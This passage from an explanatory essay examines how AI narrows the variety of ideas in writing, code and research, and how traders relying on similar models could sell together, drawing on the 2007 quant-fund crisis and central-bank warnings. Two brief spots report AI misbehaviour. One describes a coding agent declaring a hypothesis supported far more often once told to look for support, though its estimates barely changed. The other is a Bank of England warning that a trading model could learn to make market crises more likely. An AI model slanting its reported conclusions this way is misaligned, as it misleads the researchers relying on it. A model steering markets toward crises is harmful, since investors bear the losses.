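When AI supplied the metaphors, both groups became less varied, and the non-native speakers lost most of their extra variety. When it helped only with the explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before, though the explanations became more alike in style. But raters gave higher marks to individuals who had received AI's ideas, so a writer who wants good marks has a reason to choose the method that reduces variety across the group. The results on variety fit an earlier experiment, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), in which the mix of genres did not become significantly more uniform when people kept taking part in thinking up and outlining their stories.

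Programmers show the same division outside the laboratory. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Many programs contain a seed, an arbitrary number that makes their random choices repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the programs with a seed used the number 42. By May 2026, 92% did.

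Variable names and routines for loading data also became more alike, but the contestants' overall approaches did not. Burtch suggests that people tell the AI which method they want and leave it to fill in the details. But a programmer who asks only for a working program leaves the choice of method to the AI too. Contestants also have an unusually strong reason to be different, since nobody wins by submitting what everyone else did. Approaches were slightly more alike in contests with more signs of AI use, although this link was about half as strong as the one for the wording of the code.

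### One river, many models

AI suggestions narrow a group's ideas partly because the models' suggestions are so alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a slogan or a story. They gave 100 of these to 25 models, 50 times each, and used a model like the one that mapped the scientific papers to score how similar the answers were. Two answers at the same position on the map score 1.

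When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. Two Alibaba models produced identical mottos for a social media page. A writer who consults several models may therefore get several versions of one idea.

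The models do repeat themselves, but the scores exaggerate the problem because much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers that responded to one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, about 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety.

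Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be reproducing a human habit. The researchers ran a small pilot that put the same request to people, but they suspected that most of the answers they paid for came from AI.

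### When AI chooses the question or the method

AI research agents can take over the choices that Kaggle contestants kept for themselves. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had agents propose 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields. They started each run with five related papers and asked for something new. Most of the agents could also look up other papers. On average, two AI ideas in the same research area were 7.5% closer together than two human papers. Mathematics was the only field where the AI ideas were not closer together.

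More capable models did not solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the most concentrated ideas of the five models tested, even though the other four were much smaller. Mixing models helped a little, but ideas from different models were still closer together than human papers. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they started from a packet of five papers and human authors don't. But the agents' ideas stayed much closer to those five papers than did later human work that cited the same papers.

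Agents did better when they had a fixed question to answer. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) reused a project in which 73 teams of social scientists had analysed the same data to see whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the same task. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models. Most of the agents' estimates were close to the human ones.

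The agents' weakness was drawing conclusions. When Claude Code was instructed to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Varied results are of little use to a field if the researchers choosing among them see only the ones that somebody wanted.

The two experiments suggest that scientists lose less variety by asking AI how to answer a question than by asking it which question to study. But the evidence that agents vary their methods comes from one question about immigration, and they may not do so on other questions.

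AI can also make neglected subjects easier to study. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, learned from known protein structures and predicts others without the usual expense. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes evidence from particular research settings that AI can direct attention to less explored areas. It also describes two theoretical papers by the economist Joshua Gans, who treats AI as a tool for filling gaps between known results. In his models, a moderately capable AI keeps scientists in familiar areas by making work there easier, and only a very capable one leads them to attempt more novel research. If he is right, even accurate evidence that today's tools narrow research could be a poor guide to the effects of more capable ones.

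### Ways to restore variety

The easiest remedy is to change the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model to avoid clichés or to work out what other models would say and then say something different. The answers spread out on the map. Among answers that expressed a clear idea, the share giving the most common one fell from 48% to about 35% with the most effective rewordings. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so much of the new variety may have been in how the answers were phrased.

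If every user adds the same instruction, they may all move to the same second choice. Giving users different instructions avoids this. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots that AI wrote as ten different characters. It suggests that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same AI in the same way. A company that runs a writing tool could assign the characters at random, without users having to do anything.

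Models playing invented characters still produce less variety than real people. Dong and Yakura had three models imitate each of their participants, using details such as age, education and first language. The best model reached only 75.3% of the variety of the people who wrote without AI, and every set of imitations was less varied than even the work of people who had taken AI's ideas. Making the models' choices more random increased variety until the text broke down. At the highest setting, about one word in seven from one model was gibberish.

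Mixing people and AI over many rounds looks more promising. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI models or both wrote stories in successive rounds. The AI-only networks started with the most varied stories but steadily lost variety. The mixed networks started with much less variety, but gained the most and ended with the most varied stories. Most experiments, including Doshi and Hauser's, last a single round, so they may miss how people react to a pool of AI-written work. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) also criticizes existing studies for covering only a few fixed combinations of tasks, users and AI systems.

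### Worse search or less waste

A narrower range of attempts is a loss only if AI removes good ones along with the bad. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) reports some good human thinking in areas that AI's answers rarely reach. Similarly, in science, Tang and Yang found that the human papers nearest to the agents' ideas had received fewer citations than later human work on the same topics. Citations are a crude measure of value, but if the agents had been discarding only weak ideas, their proposals should have been closer to the more cited papers.

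Hao and colleagues accept that concentration can also be useful, because many scientists working on the same problem may check each other's results and reach practical solutions sooner. That is a good reason to concentrate on a problem once somebody has shown that it matters, but a weaker one at the start, when an unlucky early result can lead everyone who shares it to abandon a good option.

The gains in these experiments are also small enough that a modest loss of variety could cancel them. The largest improvement in novelty that Doshi and Hauser found was about 8%. If AI raised each chemist's chance of success by that proportion, from 10% to 10.8%, the chance that anyone found the catalyst would rise from 65% to 68%, as long as they still tried ten different approaches. With nine, it would be 64%, slightly worse than without AI. Readers' ratings don't measure the chance of success, and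 AI may improve a chemist's work far more than a story. But a laboratory that measured only how much each project improved would not notice the loss of the tenth approach.

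## What happens when traders rely on similar models

Traders who all hold the same shares can make them a worse investment, whereas ten chemists who all try the same catalyst don't make it less likely to work. When one of the traders has to sell, the price falls for the others.

A seller also needs a buyer who thinks the shares are worth the price or hopes to resell them soon at a profit. If most traders use models that lead them to sell at the same moment, the price has to fall until the few who disagree are willing to buy.

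### How one fund's sale becomes everyone's loss

Suppose five investment funds each have $100 million of their investors' money and $400 million of loans, so each holds $500 million of shares. Their lenders let them hold shares worth at most five times their investors' money. Every $100 million of shares sold lowers the price of those shares by 0.4%. One fund then loses heavily on mortgages and sells all its shares to raise cash, which lowers their price by 2%.

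If all five funds hold the same shares, the other four have now lost $10 million each. With $90 million of its own money left, each fund can hold at most $450 million of shares, but it has $490 million. It has to sell $40 million, which lowers the price again and forces another round of selling.

| Who sells | Total sold | Fall in price so far | Own money left in each of the four funds | What each must sell next |
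| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First fund | $500m | 2.0% | $90.0m | $40.0m |
| Other four | $160m | 2.6% | $87.1m | $11.5m |
| Other four | $46m | 2.8% | $86.3m | $3.2m |
| Other four | $13m | 2.9% | $86.1m | $0.9m |

By the end, each of the four other funds has lost about $14 million, although none of them owned a mortgage and nothing has happened to the companies whose shares they hold. If there were thirteen other funds instead of four, their first round of selling would total $520 million, more than the sale that started it.

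If the five funds hold different shares, the first fund's sale costs the other four nothing, and they can buy its shares at a discount, which limits the fall in price. If all five hold the same shares, the funds that know those shares best have to sell them when they are cheap.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Something like this seems to have happened to American *quantitative funds*, which choose shares with statistical models. Many of them bought shares that they expected to do well and *sold short* an equal value of others, which means they borrowed and sold those shares, hoping to buy them back for less. A rise or fall in the whole market should therefore have had little net effect on them. But in the week of August 6, 2007, some of the most successful funds had record losses. The following week, newspapers reported losses of between 5% and 30% for the month so far.

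Because the funds' positions were secret, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Every day the strategy bought the American shares that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best, betting that prices would move back. The third column is for a simulated fund that bought $4 of shares and sold $4 short for each dollar of its own money.

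| August 2007 | Simulated return without borrowing | Simulated return with borrowing | S&P 500 share index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost between 2% and 6%, depending on how it adjusted their size each day. One that closed them on Thursday evening would have lost about a quarter of its money and missed the rebound. Many real funds cut their positions that week, some because they had reached limits set by their lenders.

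Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund had sold a portfolio like the others', probably to raise cash after losses on mortgages and other loans. The overall market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in share prices could not explain the first losses. The quick rebound suggests that the shares had become cheap only because somebody was selling them in a hurry. But the evidence can't show whether lenders forced the first sale or a manager chose to reduce risk, and Khandani and Lo stress that their account is tentative.

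In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and found signs of heavy selling for 45 minutes on August 1 and again on the morning of August 6. They also suspected that from August 8, some of the funds that usually bought from hurried sellers and resold later had withdrawn. Unlike the stock exchange's official dealers, these funds had no duty to keep trading. If they did withdraw, similar portfolios caused only part of the damage, and the loss of willing buyers caused the rest.

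### Why the funds were so alike

The funds developed their models separately and in secret, but they searched the same historical prices and company accounts, so they tended to find the same patterns. Many also bought risk-measurement software from the same few vendors. Like the corn growers' seed, their portfolios had shared components that an investor would not have seen by comparing the funds' names and managers.

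Success had also attracted imitators. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998, before trading costs, but only 0.13% in 2007, after far more money had gone into this kind of trading. To match the 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have had to borrow more than four times as much relative to its own money.

Khandani and Lo expect money to leave a crowded strategy eventually, which raises returns for those who remain and then attracts new money. This gives traders a reason to differ, much as rising prices at popular carriers did in the simulated freight market. But before August 2007, funds seem to have responded to shrinking profits by borrowing more. A manager who borrowed less than her rivals would have reported worse results every year until the crisis and might have lost her clients by then.

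The forecasts may not have been wrong. Khandani and Lo imagine funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even number. If many funds did this and a large one suddenly closed its positions, they would all lose money, however well or badly the rule worked in normal times.

The funds misjudged the risk. Goldman Sachs's finance chief said that his firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which should practically never happen if price changes follow the usual bell curve. Khandani and Lo reasonably conclude that the estimates of normal movement were wrong. Past prices could not show the danger of a mass sale that had not happened before, so every fund that relied on them missed the same danger.

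### What central banks have seen and what they warn of

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole British financial system, examined AI in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). It reported that fast-trading firms and model-driven hedge funds mostly built their own models, and that no single technique seemed to beat the others. People still supervised the more complex models, and trading by fully autonomous AI did not appear widespread. In a survey of British financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

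The committee warns about what could happen if this changes. Traders might come to rely on a few purchased or open models, on the same data, or on very similar designs, and so take the same positions. In a crisis they might then all have to sell at once. Banks that used the same faulty component could also misjudge the same loans. The committee also warns that, even without such similarity, a trading model might learn that market crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely.

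It also suggested that AI might help firms notice that they have borrowed too much before prices suddenly fall, and that investment managers could use AI to tailor portfolios to each client, which would make clients' holdings less alike.

Firms' practice of building their own models is only mildly reassuring, because the quantitative funds of 2007 did so too. Evidence that the firms' positions differ would be a better sign, but the committee did not publish any. *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Bank was warning that firms were using AI in trading and in judging credit risk. This shows that firms are moving towards using AI for the decisions the committee worried about, but not that those decisions have become more alike.

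Officials elsewhere have given similar warnings. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said in October 2025 that herd-like behaviour could follow if too many institutions used the same models and specialised hardware (reported in Insurance Journal, 2025). Zhang (2026), an official of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, made the same point about models, data and decision rules in a Hong Kong speech, *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence and digital finance*. He added that these risks were not fundamentally new, but that AI could make them larger, faster and harder to see. He was giving his own views and offered no measurements.

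### Language models in herding games

Experiments can test whether AI traders copy one another. In a standard example, an asset is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing, and each trader privately receives a tip that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders get favorable tips and buy. The third gets an unfavorable tip, but the three tips together still make it 70% likely that the asset is worth $100. If the price is still $50, she should ignore her own tip and buy, and so should everyone after her. If the first two tips were wrong, every later trader makes the same mistake.

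This changes when the price responds to trades. After the first two purchases, there is an 84% chance that the asset is valuable, so the price should be about $84. The third trader thinks it is worth $70, so she should sell. Her sale then gives other traders new information.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments of this kind with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information rather than on market trends, and made more rational decisions than people had. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI investment advice could lead to fewer of the price bubbles that arise when people follow the crowd. But they could get the models to herd where herding was the best choice by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. A fund manager's instructions might therefore matter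 as much as the model's usual tendency.

In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Haoyang Liu points out that AI's effect on market stability is uncertain for two reasons. AI might have fewer human biases or reproduce them, and more herding might or might not make markets less stable.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between types of AI in another experiment, where AI investors decided whether to withdraw their money from a fund. If many withdraw at once, the fund has to sell assets cheaply, and the investors who stayed bear the loss. Some of the investors were *Q-learning* programs, which try different actions and gradually favour those that have earned the most. They coordinated well but were prone to extreme rushes to withdraw. Language models were less prone to this,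 but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

In this game, variety among the language models helped prevent a run. Language models don't always vary this much. In the freight simulation, most of them chose the same carrier. So a supervisor can't assume that one type of AI, or one experiment, represents the rest.

### Making the same mistake without copying

Herding experiments leave out one way that traders can all be wrong at once. The experimenter gives each trader an independent tip, so five tips that are each right 70% of the time will all be wrong only 0.24% of the time. In a real market, a fund's tip may come from a model that analyzes a company's accounts. If five funds use the same model on the same accounts, they may all get the same tip, which at the same accuracy would be wrong 30% of the time. The funds would then make the same mistake even though each relies on its own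 information and doesn't know what the others are doing.

Using models from different suppliers would help only partly, because such models often make the same mistakes. The funds of 2007 also reached similar portfolios without needing to watch each other, because they used similar data and methods.

Hiding traders' orders from one another for longer would reduce copying but would not make their models less alike. To detect shared mistakes, a supervisor could give the firms' models the same news and accounts, then compare the trades they propose. Hansen and Lee's result is reassuring about imitation but provides little evidence about mistakes the models share.

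### What supervisors can do

Testing one firm at a time can miss the losses that come from firms selling together. In the invented example, if a supervisor asked each fund how a 2% fall in prices would affect it, each would report losing $10 million and selling $40 million of shares. Only a test that added up their sales would show the further price falls and the loss of $14 million. The Bank of England has run a system-wide exercise that examined this kind of joint selling, and the Financial Policy Committee has suggested using such exercises to study AI.

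Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament in April 2026 that the Bank was simulating AI risks and that its tests would focus on herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that she was responding to a parliamentary committee's complaint that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. In June she suggested that AI agents in markets might need more sophisticated regulation, according to The Next Web (2026).

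Supervisors also want to know which suppliers firms have in common. The Financial Policy Committee plans to track the market shares of AI suppliers and survey firms about their use of AI, and may also collect reports of incidents and near misses. British regulators have rules for outside companies whose failure could disrupt the financial system, and these could be applied to AI suppliers. A list of shared suppliers would help reveal when firms use the same model, but it would miss separately built models that had learned the same patterns from the same data. Records of firms' positions would be more useful for detecting those. Khandani and Lo supported a 2004 proposal by Getmansky, Lo and Mei for a financial markets safety board that would study every major failure, much as the National Transportation Safety Board studies transport accidents.

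Other remedies work even if nobody knows which models are alike. An advisory report from the European Systemic Risk Board (2025) proposes adjusting the rules on how much capital and ready cash firms must hold, and improving *circuit breakers*, which halt trading after a sharp price move. It also proposes requiring some AI providers to share in the losses. Limits on borrowing are especially effective in the example. If each fund could hold only three times its own money, the first fund's sale would cost each of the others about $4 million instead of $14 million, even though their portfolios were still identical. However, the limit would also reduce the funds' profits in good years.

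Rules can also make firms more alike. The economist Avinash Persaud warned in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000) that regulators were encouraging banks to adopt similar systems for measuring risk from recent market prices. When prices became more volatile, banks following these systems would all sell the same assets. Firms may also adopt the same method without a regulator's encouragement. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) quotes researchers who expected AI to speed up the adoption of whichever risk methods seemed best, and so strengthen the forces behind bank runs and hurried sales.

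In the example, all four funds sell because their lenders apply the same limit. If two of the funds had lenders who allowed holdings worth up to six times a fund's own money, those two would not have to sell, and the price would fall by 2.4% instead of 2.9%. But those two funds would also be closer to ruin if something worse happened.

Persaud's objection is strongest against rules that set how every firm measures risk or when it sells. It is weaker against a rule that makes firms build up extra capital in good times and lets them use it in a crisis, which can spare them from having to sell. Stress tests can have the same fault as common risk systems if supervisors keep reusing one published scenario, because every firm then has a reason to hold whatever does well in it. Supervisors can reduce this problem by changing the scenarios often and accepting different ways of passing.
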